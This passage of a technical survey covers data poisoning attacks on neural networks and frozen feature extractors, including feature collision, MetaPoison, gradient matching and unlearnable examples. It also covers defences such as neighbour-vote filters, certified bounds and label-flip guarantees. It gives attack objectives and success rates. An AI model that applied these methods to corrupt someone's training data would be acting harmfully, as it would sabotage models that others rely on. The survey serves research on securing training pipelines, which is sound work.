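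To make the poisons harder to separate from the target, the attacker blended 30% of the target image with 70% of each base image before optimising the poison, and used many poisons made from different base images. The network then had to learn features that separated all of the poisons from the target, even though each contained a faint copy of it.

With 50 poisons, or about 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. An ablation test showed that the attack needed the optimised collision, the variety of base images and the overlay.

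Even in these attacks, the boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, compared with an average of 23 degrees for a linear head on frozen features. Retraining every layer instead moved the target into the base class in feature space. A linear head can't change the target's features, so it can misclassify the target only by changing how it scores them.

Unusual targets seemed easier to attack. The attack flipped 70% of the 50 correctly classified airplanes with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% of random airplanes. This gap could be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors if the 53% comes from 30 trials, as other results for random targets in the paper do.

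*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reproduced this type of attack with 50 poisons on a similar small AlexNet and got an even higher success rate, 92%. But the rate fell to 4% when the victim used a ResNet-18, and to 7% when each pixel could change by at most 8 levels. The paper also shows a cat image that the unrestricted attack altered beyond recognition. Shafahi's end-to-end result therefore depends heavily on an old, small network and on conspicuous changes to the images, and those changes weaken the claim that the attack is clean-label.

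### Attacks designed for networks that change

An attacker can also account for how the network will respond to the poison, instead of hoping that a collision survives that response. Years before Engstrom's group used metagradients, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to do this by differentiating through the victim's training run. They ran the training updates backwards to recover the intermediate weights, which avoided storing them. The method applies in principle to any learner that updates its weights smoothly, though according to Huang and colleagues, it compromised simple models but not deep networks. Muñoz-González's group concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learners.

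Huang's MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead. Starting from some weights $\theta_0$, it calculates

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the poisoned data and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The attacker then alters the poisons to reduce the loss at $\theta_2$ on the target, labelled with the class the attacker wants.

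Two steps only crudely approximate 200 passes through the data, but a more exact calculation could produce worse poisons. The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights, and poisons made for one network at one stage of training tend not to work on another. MetaPoison therefore averages the gradient over 24 networks at different stages. After every change to the poisons, each network trains for one more pass, and networks that finish training restart from new random weights.

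Huang's group gave the attacker the pre-trained weights that the victim would start from, and the victim then retrained the whole network. About 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100% success rate. Against networks trained from scratch, 500 poisons, or 1% of the data, succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The victim trained every layer in both experiments, so a frozen extractor cannot explain why the first attack needed fewer poisons. The difference suggests that much of the attacker's advantage comes from knowing the starting weights, although the victims also trained for different lengths of time.

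MetaPoison's successful poisons did not collide with the target in feature space. They also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service with an undisclosed architecture and training method, where poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a success rate above 15%.

Geiping's group found a way to do without the look-ahead and most of the networks. If an attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, the target's gradient would pull the network towards the wrong answer. Their attack, gradient matching, alters images with honest labels until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. It minimises

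$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot\sum_j g_j}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\big\lVert\sum_j g_j\big\rVert},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's chosen label, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on poison $j$ with its own label. The gradients cover the weights in every layer.

Aligning the gradients of the poisoned data and the mislabelled target should work because, when they point in roughly the same direction, a small gradient descent step on the poisoned data also lowers the loss on the target. Geiping and colleagues proved that repeating such steps drives the network towards a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights. In a test on a ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive on average during the victim's training, but this depends on the poisons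 transferring from one set of weights to another.

Gradient matching has a simple form on a frozen extractor. The following derivation, which is original to this report, uses a two-class logistic head without an offset. Let $y$ be the label of both the poisons and the mislabelled target, and let $p_t$ and $p_j$ be the probabilities that the head gives to the other class. The gradients are

$$g_t=-y\,p_t\,f(x_t),\qquad g_j=-y\,p_j\,f(x_j).$$

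With a single poison, the probabilities cancel, so only the angle between $f(x_j)$ and $f(x_t)$ remains. The attacker therefore needs a poison whose features point in the same direction as the target's, which is close to a feature collision. With several poisons, a weighted average of their features must point in that direction. This resembles Bullseye Polytope, except that the weights are the $p_j$. The large practical difference between gradient matching and feature collision comes from the gradients of the earlier layers, which feature collision does not use.

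Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with 1% poisoned data. They used ten targets and trained eight victim networks for each. The table gives success rates in per cent. MetaPoison used its own full procedure, while the other three attacks shared a common procedure.

| Attack | Six-layer network, changes up to 32 levels | ResNet-18, changes up to 16 levels |
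|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86 | 90 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79 | 4 |
| Feature collision | 53 | 1 |
| MetaPoison | 35 | 43 |

The collision objectives almost always fail on the ResNet-18, as expected if features move during training, but they succeed surprisingly often on the shallower network, where the test also allowed pixel changes twice as large. A collision can therefore work without a frozen extractor. Huang's group had found a 0% success rate for feature collision against networks trained from scratch. The larger pixel changes and Geiping's extra steps, such as keeping the best of several restarts, may explain the difference.

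The victim's data augmentation can still disrupt gradient matching. In one test, the attack succeeded every time when neither side used augmentation, but only 33% of the time when only the victim used it. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also randomly cropped and flipped the poisons during optimisation.

The attack also scales to ImageNet. With 0.05% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 levels, it succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a GPU, while the researchers estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. An attacker therefore no longer necessarily needs much computation to poison a whole network, even though the victim needs a lot to train it.

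### The same attacks in both settings

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* makes the most direct comparison by testing the same attacks on frozen extractors and on networks trained from scratch. The frozen-extractor tests are those described earlier, and all tests use the same pixel limit. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker had 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, again 1% of the data, and 250 on TinyImageNet, where the training set was twice as large. The table gives success rates in per cent.

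| Attack | CIFAR-10: known extractor | CIFAR-10: other extractors | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: known extractor | TinyImageNet: other extractors | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26 | Not tested | Not tested | 32 |

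(The study's appendix gives 16% and 24% for the first two attacks on the known CIFAR-10 extractor, which does not change their order.)

Every collision-type attack works better against a known frozen extractor than against a network trained from scratch, often by a wide margin.

On CIFAR-10, the difference between an unknown extractor and training from scratch is about 6 points, too small to be sure of with 100 trials per test. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better against networks trained from scratch than against unknown frozen extractors. But the network trained from scratch had the same architecture as the attacker's, and the unknown extractors did not, so the result may reflect matching architectures more than freezing. It also comes from only 25 trials, with a standard error of about 10 points.

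The comparison depends on the choice of attack. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 22% for feature collision on a known frozen extractor. The 26% is an average over three architectures, and the rate was 45% when the victim's architecture matched the attacker's. Geiping's group reported a higher average of about 30% on the same benchmark, and reached 41% by making the poisons with two networks of each architecture.

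An attacker who can choose the best method for each setting still does far better against the known extractor, where Bullseye Polytope reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet. The table doesn't include gradient matching on frozen extractors, but gradient matching would probably do well there too, since it reduces to something close to Bullseye Polytope on a linear head.

### Unlearnable examples

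Indiscriminate attacks are a clear exception. For example, an unlearnable-example attack adds a little noise to every training image, so that a network trained on the altered images performs badly on normal ones. People can use it to make their photographs useless to anyone who trains on them without permission.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* tested a version called error-minimising noise on linear heads. Most poisoning attacks try to increase a loss, but here the attacker chooses the noise $\delta_i$ for each image to make the training loss as small as possible:

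$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L\big(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,\theta\big).$$

The noise becomes an easy way to predict the label. A network can learn to use the noise instead of the content of the image, and then has no basis for classifying a test image without the noise.

The researchers compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The results for training from scratch come from the paper that introduced the attack. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, before and after the attack.

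| What the victim trains | ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 94.8 → 19.9 | 94.4 → 18.9 |
| All layers, from pre-trained weights | 95.2 → 68.8 | 95.1 → 66.1 |
| Linear head only | 89.7 → 82.2 | 93.0 → 85.2 |

The pre-training in the column headings applies only to the second and third rows. The attack lowers accuracy by about 75 points when the network is trained from scratch, but by less than 8 when only a linear head is trained. The head is less accurate than the full network on clean data, but after the attack it is 13 points more accurate with one extractor and 19 with the other. The first two rows also show that good starting weights protect the network considerably even when nothing is frozen.

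One likely reason is that a network must learn to detect the clue before it can exploit it. A frozen extractor can't develop new filters for the noise, so the head can only use existing features that the noise happens to change. The attack's objective also suits a head poorly, because noise that lowers an image's loss tends to push its features further onto the correct side of the boundary. A head trained on such features may still draw the boundary in roughly the right place.

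This result shows that an attacker with a much larger budget can do less damage to a frozen extractor than to a network that learns its own features. It covers only one attack on one data set, so linear heads may not resist every attack that alters the whole training set.

The same researchers found that requiring poisons to look normal reduced the effect of their main pixel-based attack on a frozen extractor by 27 points, compared with about 10 in their earlier work on end-to-end training. They conclude that normal-looking poisons are harder to make for a frozen extractor. Part of the gap may arise because the unrestricted attack was so strong on frozen features that it had more effect to lose. Even so, an indiscriminate attacker has to move the decision boundary for many test images at once, and the fixed extractor often hindered this in these experiments.

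## How far a linear head can be protected

A fixed extractor helps the defender as well as the attacker, because the defender can compute the deep features of every submitted image before training. Some researchers use these features to try to find and delete the poisons. Others accept that a few poisons will get through and try to prove that they can do only limited harm. A third group measures how many changes a data set can withstand before a prediction changes. Success at one of these goals may not carry over to the others. For example, even if no attack on a data set can raise the overall error by much, the predictions for individual test images may still be easy to change.

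### Voting among neighbours

A collision poison carries the base label, but its features lie among images of the target's class, so its label disagrees with those of its neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter on this disagreement:

1. The defender runs every training image through the extractor.
2. For each image, the defender finds the $k$ other training images whose features are closest in ordinary straight-line distance.
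3. The defender finds the most common label among those $k$ neighbours.
4. If the image's own label is different, the defender discards the image.
5. The defender trains on whatever remains.

The choice of $k$ matters because poisons aimed at one target lie close together and so count among each other's nearest neighbors. With $n$ poisons, $k$ should be greater than $2n$ so that images of the target's class outnumber the poisons among those neighbors. The defender doesn't know $n$ but can choose a $k$ large enough for any plausible value of it.

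Peri's group first tested the filter on the attack that Shafahi's group designed for end-to-end training, with 50 poisons per target and a small AlexNet. They made 16 sets of poisons and counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. The filter used features from a network trained on clean data, which a defender with a trusted frozen extractor could also do.

| Filter | Poisons removed, out of 800 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
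|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote, $k=5000$ | 799 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Distance from the class centre | 395 | 1.0% | 50% |
| One-class SVM (an outlier detector) | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The second test, which is closer to the frozen-feature case, used the Convex Polytope setup with five poisons and 500 clean images. The neighbour vote and the distance filter both removed nearly all the poisons. But the neighbour vote also removed 4.3% of the clean images (about 22), and the distance filter removed 9.1% (about 45). Those losses are noticeable for someone who froze the extractor because labels were scarce.

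A small data set also limits $k$. In the underwater classifier with 13 labelled images per category, a $k$ much above 13 would draw most of the neighbours from other categories. With $k=13$, the rule allows for at most six poisons.

### What the vote can miss

The vote can catch a poison only if most of its neighbours come from a class other than its label. Suppose the target is an unusual fish whose five nearest training images are three dogs and two fish. A poison labelled "dog" that collides with it in feature space will normally have the same neighbours, so the filter will keep it. Shafahi's group recommended outliers and images near the decision boundary as targets, so an attacker may choose such a target even without knowing about the filter.

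In some attacks, such as MetaPoison, the successful poisons did not collide with the target in feature space, so a filter that looks for misplaced labels is less likely to catch them. Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might notice their altered images in feature space, but an image's features can shift a lot without moving it into another class.

An attacker can also use many poisons to outvote the clean images. For $k=5000$ this takes about 2,500 poisons in one place, which is probably unrealistic. A filter that measures only the distance to the nearest neighbours and ignores their labels is much easier to defeat, because a handful of poisons placed side by side will look normal. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks that evade outlier detectors in this way. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) objects more generally that such detectors rely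 on poisons lying far from clean data, and that a careful attacker can place them closer.

### A bound on the overall damage

A filter that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for a limit on the damage any indiscriminate attack could do to a linear classifier trained on filtered data.

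They studied two filters. Write $x$ for a feature vector, $c_y$ for the centre of class $y$, and $c_{-y}$ for the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps points within a certain distance of their class centre, and the slab filter looks only at the position along the line between the two centres:

$$\lVert x-c_y\rVert\le r_y, \qquad \left|(x-c_y)\cdot(c_y-c_{-y})\right|\le t_y.$$

The defender sets the thresholds $r_y$ and $t_y$ to discard a chosen share of the data.

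Now let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. For any weights $w$, define

$$U(w)=\text{average clean loss}+\varepsilon\times\text{largest loss of any point that passes the filter}.$$

Training minimizes the total loss on the clean data and the surviving poisons, so the total it reaches is at most $U(w)$ for every $w$ the defender could have chosen. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone is at most the smallest value of $U(w)$, whatever poisons the attacker picks.

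For example, suppose some weights have an average clean loss of 0.05, and every point that passes the filter has a loss of at most 0.15 under those weights. Then even 30% poison cannot push the clean training loss above $0.05+0.3\times0.15=0.095$. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 9.5% of the clean training examples are misclassified.

To find good weights, Steinhardt's group repeatedly finds the worst point under the current weights that the filter lets through, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on that point and the clean data. Together, these points also form an attack. For a fixed filter and a convex loss, the gap between the limit and the damage this attack does to the training loss shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the researchers can tell whether the limit is needlessly high.

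The result is a guarantee about test error only if the training loss is close to the test loss and the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter. The first assumption is questionable for the dog-and-fish features, which outnumber the images, although regularisation helps. The calculation also needs the clean data, which a real victim wouldn't have separately from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed classifier.

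### Dogs and fish under the filters

Steinhardt's group trained a linear SVM on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish features, with a clean test error of about 1%. They first assumed that the defender knew the true class centres. With 30% poison, the certified limit on the error was 10%, and none of their attacks raised the actual error above 4%.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that include the poisons. With 30% poison, the attacker can shift the estimated centres and so rotate the slab, which lets through points far outside the clean data. The error then rose to 22%. On the digits 1 and 7, it rose to 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% with the true centres. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still certify both data sets, because so few points hardly move a centre.

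One remedy is to fit the filter on data the attacker could not alter. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a defence that splits a trusted data set by class, trains an outlier detector on each class, and applies the detectors to new, untrusted data. This removes the attacker's influence over the filter if the trusted data resemble the new data.

Some data sets are vulnerable to poisoning even when the defender knows the true class centres. With only 3% poison, the error of a classifier for IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the task, and Steinhardt's group argue that these irrelevant features make the filter permissive.

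If each feature varies independently by about 0.1, a typical point lies about $0.1\sqrt{2048}\approx4.5$ from its class centre with 2,048 features, and about 30 with 89,527. The sphere's radius must be at least that large to keep ordinary data, but an attacker can place a poisoned point that full distance from the centre in one harmful direction. Extra features therefore give the attacker more room unless they also move the classes apart.

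Dogs and fish were among the vulnerable data sets in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, so much of their resilience here probably comes from the filter, not from the features alone.

### Attacks that expect a filter

The same three researchers then studied attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They allowed the attacker at most 3% poison and required the attack to work against each of five filters. Two were the sphere and the slab. The other three removed, respectively, points with a high training loss, points outside the main directions of variation, and points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter discarded 5% of each class.

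Koh and colleagues' attacks concentrate the poisons in very few places, so that the poisons make each other look normal. They proved that this does not weaken the attack against a two-class SVM or logistic regression, as long as the set of points that pass the filter is fixed and convex, because one location per class is enough to reproduce the effect of any set of poisons.

For an SVM the reason is easy to see. Each poison with a positive hinge loss pulls on the weights in proportion to its feature vector. Poisons of one class at $(2,0)$ and $(0,4)$ therefore pull exactly as hard as two copies at their average, $(1,2)$. The average also passes a convex filter if both originals do. (A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to the copies.)

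The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool by crowding, since a few points barely move the centres. Koh's group handle these by restricting the search to points that the filters accept. They developed three versions of the attack:

- The influence attack follows the implicit gradient and moves each poison back inside the permitted region after every step.
- The KKT attack chooses harmful weights first and then finds poisons that produce them, on the principle that Lu's group later used in gradient cancelling.
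- The min-max attack adapts the alternating procedure from the 2017 paper, again using chosen weights so that the poisons end up with a low loss.

The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron emails, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds. Despite the filters, the best attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

On dogs and fish, Koh and colleagues report results only for the influence attack, which raised the error from 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3% (54 poisons). Without filters, Suya's group needed only 32 poisons to raise the error of an SVM on the same features to about 10%. The two SVMs may have had different regularisation, but the filters appear to increase the number of poisons the attack needs.

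Different filtering thresholds probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the 8% error and the claim that this data set is safe at low poisoning rates. The 2017 thresholds could exclude 30% of the clean data, whereas the later filters discarded only 5% of each class and so constrained the attacker less. A tighter filter is safer but discards more usable labeled data.

Some filters also gave much more protection than others. Without the sphere filter, an attacker could move the classifier almost anywhere. Without the slab filter, 1% poison would have raised the dog-and-fish error to 8%. The neighbour-distance filter and the filter based on directions of variation added almost no protection. This result may not apply to Peri's filter, which uses labels, while Koh's does not.

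Regularisation was an unreliable defence. On Enron, error under the sphere filter generally rose as the defender regularised more strongly, because the classifier became less able to fit both the clean emails and the poisons. In the earlier ridge example, by contrast, a strong penalty protected the target from a single collision. A defender who raises the penalty to protect individual images may therefore make an indiscriminate attack more damaging.

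Koh and colleagues' dog-and-fish figures are pessimistic because the attacker could choose the poisons' labels and could use any feature vectors without finding images that produce them. Lu's experiments, described earlier, suggest that the freedom to use any feature vectors matters a lot.

### Low overall error and easy single targets

On this data set, Shafahi's group got every target image misclassified by adding one poisoned training image per target, while Steinhardt's group certified a limit on average test loss under far larger attacks. The results are compatible because changing the prediction for one image barely affects the average.

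The 10% certificate doesn't restrict which of the 600 test images the classifier gets wrong, so an attacker who targets a single image can succeed while staying well within the limit. An error of 8% means 48 mistakes, and the certificate permits 60. Changing the prediction on the target image changes the error by only 0.17 percentage points.

No bound on average loss could realistically close this gap. Each misclassified image contributes at least 1 to the total hinge loss, or $1/600\approx0.0017$ to the average. The bound would have to be below 0.0017 to rule out even one flip, but the clean SVM already has an average test loss of about 0.05.

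The filters may still help. A poison that has nearly the same features as a typical fish but carries the label "dog" lies near the wrong end of the line between the two class centres, so a reasonably tight slab filter should remove it. A poison aimed at a fish near the boundary may pass. Koh and colleagues say that the influence and KKT attacks can also aim at one target without modification, so an attacker who knows the filter could use them to search for a targeted poison that it accepts.

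### Guarantees against flipped labels

Another type of guarantee covers the prediction for a single test image. The classifier would have given that image the same label even if an attacker had changed some number of training labels. This attacker cannot alter images.

For a head trained by ridge regression, a defender can count the necessary flips exactly. Let $F$ be the table of training features, with one row per image. The score of a target is a weighted sum of the training labels,

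$$s(x_t)=\sum_i a_i y_i,\qquad a_i=f(x_t)^\top(F^\top F+\mu I)^{-1}f(x_i),$$

and the weights $a_i$ don't depend on the labels at all. Flipping label $i$ changes the score by $-2a_iy_i$. To find the fewest flips that change a positive score to a negative one, the defender sorts the products $a_iy_i$ from largest to smallest and flips from the top.

In the earlier ridge example, with 20 training images and a negligible penalty, each label contributes $1/21$ to the target's score of $20/21$. Flipping ten labels brings the score to zero, and flipping eleven makes it negative. But adding one collision, without flipping any labels, was enough to change the prediction, so a classifier that tolerates many flipped labels can still be vulnerable to a single poison.

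For other classifiers, the defender can train on deliberately noisy labels and take a vote. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, by Rosenfeld, Winston, Ravikumar and Kolter (2020), belongs to this family of methods. A simple version of the argument runs as follows. The defender flips each label at random with probability $q<\tfrac12$, trains a classifier, repeats this many times, and uses the majority prediction. If an attacker has already changed $r$ labels, the probability of any outcome can rise by at most a factor of

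$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^r.$$

Suppose $q=0.3$ and 99.9% of the noisy classifiers agree on a prediction. Seven malicious flips can raise the other class's share from 0.1% to at most 38%, so the prediction doesn't change. Eight flips could raise it above half. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same level of agreement, but makes that agreement harder to reach.

Both calculations assume that the features stay the same when labels change. This is true if the extractor is a public network trained without the victim's labels, but not if it was trained or fine-tuned on labels that the attacker can flip.

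### The fewest flips that could matter

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, define a data set's robustness for a given target as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the attacker's chosen label. This definition does not assume a particular training method.

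Deciding whether an attacker can give a target a chosen label with fewer than a given number of label flips is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every data set. The proof converts vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a training set. The task in vertex cover is to find the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. Each point and each link becomes a training example, and the target gets the chosen label only if the attacker flips the labels of enough examples to form a cover. For a triangle, that takes two flips.

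As printed, the construction works only for classifiers without an offset. A classifier with all weights equal to 2 and an offset of −3 satisfies every requirement with no flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero example with a positive label repairs the proof.

The smallest number of poisoned examples needed to give a target a chosen label is hard to find exactly, so Gupta's group built a tool that computes lower and upper bounds on it. For the lower bound, the tool splits the training data into parts, finds the exact number for each part and adds up the results. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target with the chosen label, trains a classifier, and counts how many of the original examples that classifier gets wrong.

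The paper's introduction says that average robustness can be as low as 3%, but its results show averages from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to over 30% for loan applications. These are averages of an upper bound, so the true values may be lower. In one case, changing the labels of two training images out of more than a thousand was enough for some linear classifier to classify a 0 as a 4.

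Five of the 15 data sets are text represented by 768 features from the language model BERT, which makes them close to the frozen-feature case.

| BERT data set | Training examples | Average upper bound | Average lower bound | Target gets chosen label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 6,920 | 1,142 (16%) | 0.0 | 97% |
| Speech | 9,632 | 891 (9%) | 0.1 | 54% |
| Emo | 11,678 | 2,153 (18%) | 560 | 97% |
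| Essays | 11,678 | 351 (3%) | 0.0 | 22% |
| Tweet | 18,000 | 3,795 (21%) | 0.3 | 99% |

The last column shows how often the flips behind the upper bound worked when the researchers trained a new classifier on the altered labels. For the handwritten digits, they worked only 17% of the time. A suitable classifier existed every time, but ordinary training usually produced a different one. The two-flip example is therefore a reason for caution about the data, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack on a trained model.

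The measure can also overstate safety. It requires a classifier that fits every label after the flips, so on noisy data the count includes examples that a linear classifier would misclassify anyway and that an attacker doesn't need to flip. On the SST data, an earlier method based on influence functions found sets averaging 248 flips for 97% of the targets, though these sets worked only about half the time.

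For a head with more features than training images, the measure is of little use to a defender. If the feature vectors of the 1,800 dog and fish images and of the target are linearly independent, then for each of the two labels, some linear classifier fits all the clean data and gives the target that label. The robustness is therefore zero even without an attack. A similar effect probably explains most of the near-zero lower bounds in the table, because the tool often split the data into parts with fewer examples than features. The 560 for Emo is harder to explain.

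A defender can also try to repair mislabelled data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a method that replaces each training label with the most common label among the example's nearest neighbours. This can correct scattered label flips. It would also relabel a collision poison surrounded by images of the target's class, and the poison would then help the classifier label the target correctly.

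### Some targets are much harder to flip

An average success rate can hide large differences between test images. Xu and colleagues tried to predict these differences without running an attack. They trained classifiers on clean data from many random starting points and recorded how often each one labeled a test image correctly throughout training. For linear heads, they used the classifier's confidence in the correct label instead.

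The frozen-feature test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a linear head trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, with 1% poison. It compared the highest- and lowest-scoring images, keeping only those that every clean head classified correctly at the end of training.

| Attack on a frozen extractor | Success on high-scoring targets | Success on low-scoring targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
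| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Feature collision almost never worked on the harder images, but Bullseye Polytope still flipped the predictions for about half of them. A consistently correct prediction therefore only partly protects an image when the attacker knows the extractor.

Adding more poisons helped little against hard targets. In tests on networks trained from scratch, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased gradient matching's success rate on ten high-scoring images from 64% to 73%. On ten low-scoring images, it succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

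A defender could use the score to decide which predictions to check again, for instance with a person or another model. But the defender usually lacks the test image's true label, which is needed to compute the score, so Xu's group also propose counting how often the classifier gives its most frequent answer. Both scores predict attack success less well for ordinary images than the comparison of extremes suggests. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation between attack success and the original score was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.14 for gradient matching. For the score that doesn't use true labels, the correlations were −0.39 and −0.10.

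The score also failed on TinyImageNet, where Xu and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch. In one comparison, gradient matching flipped 66% of the targets predicted to be hardest and only 25% of those predicted to be easiest. They attribute this to underfitting, since each class had only 500 training images.
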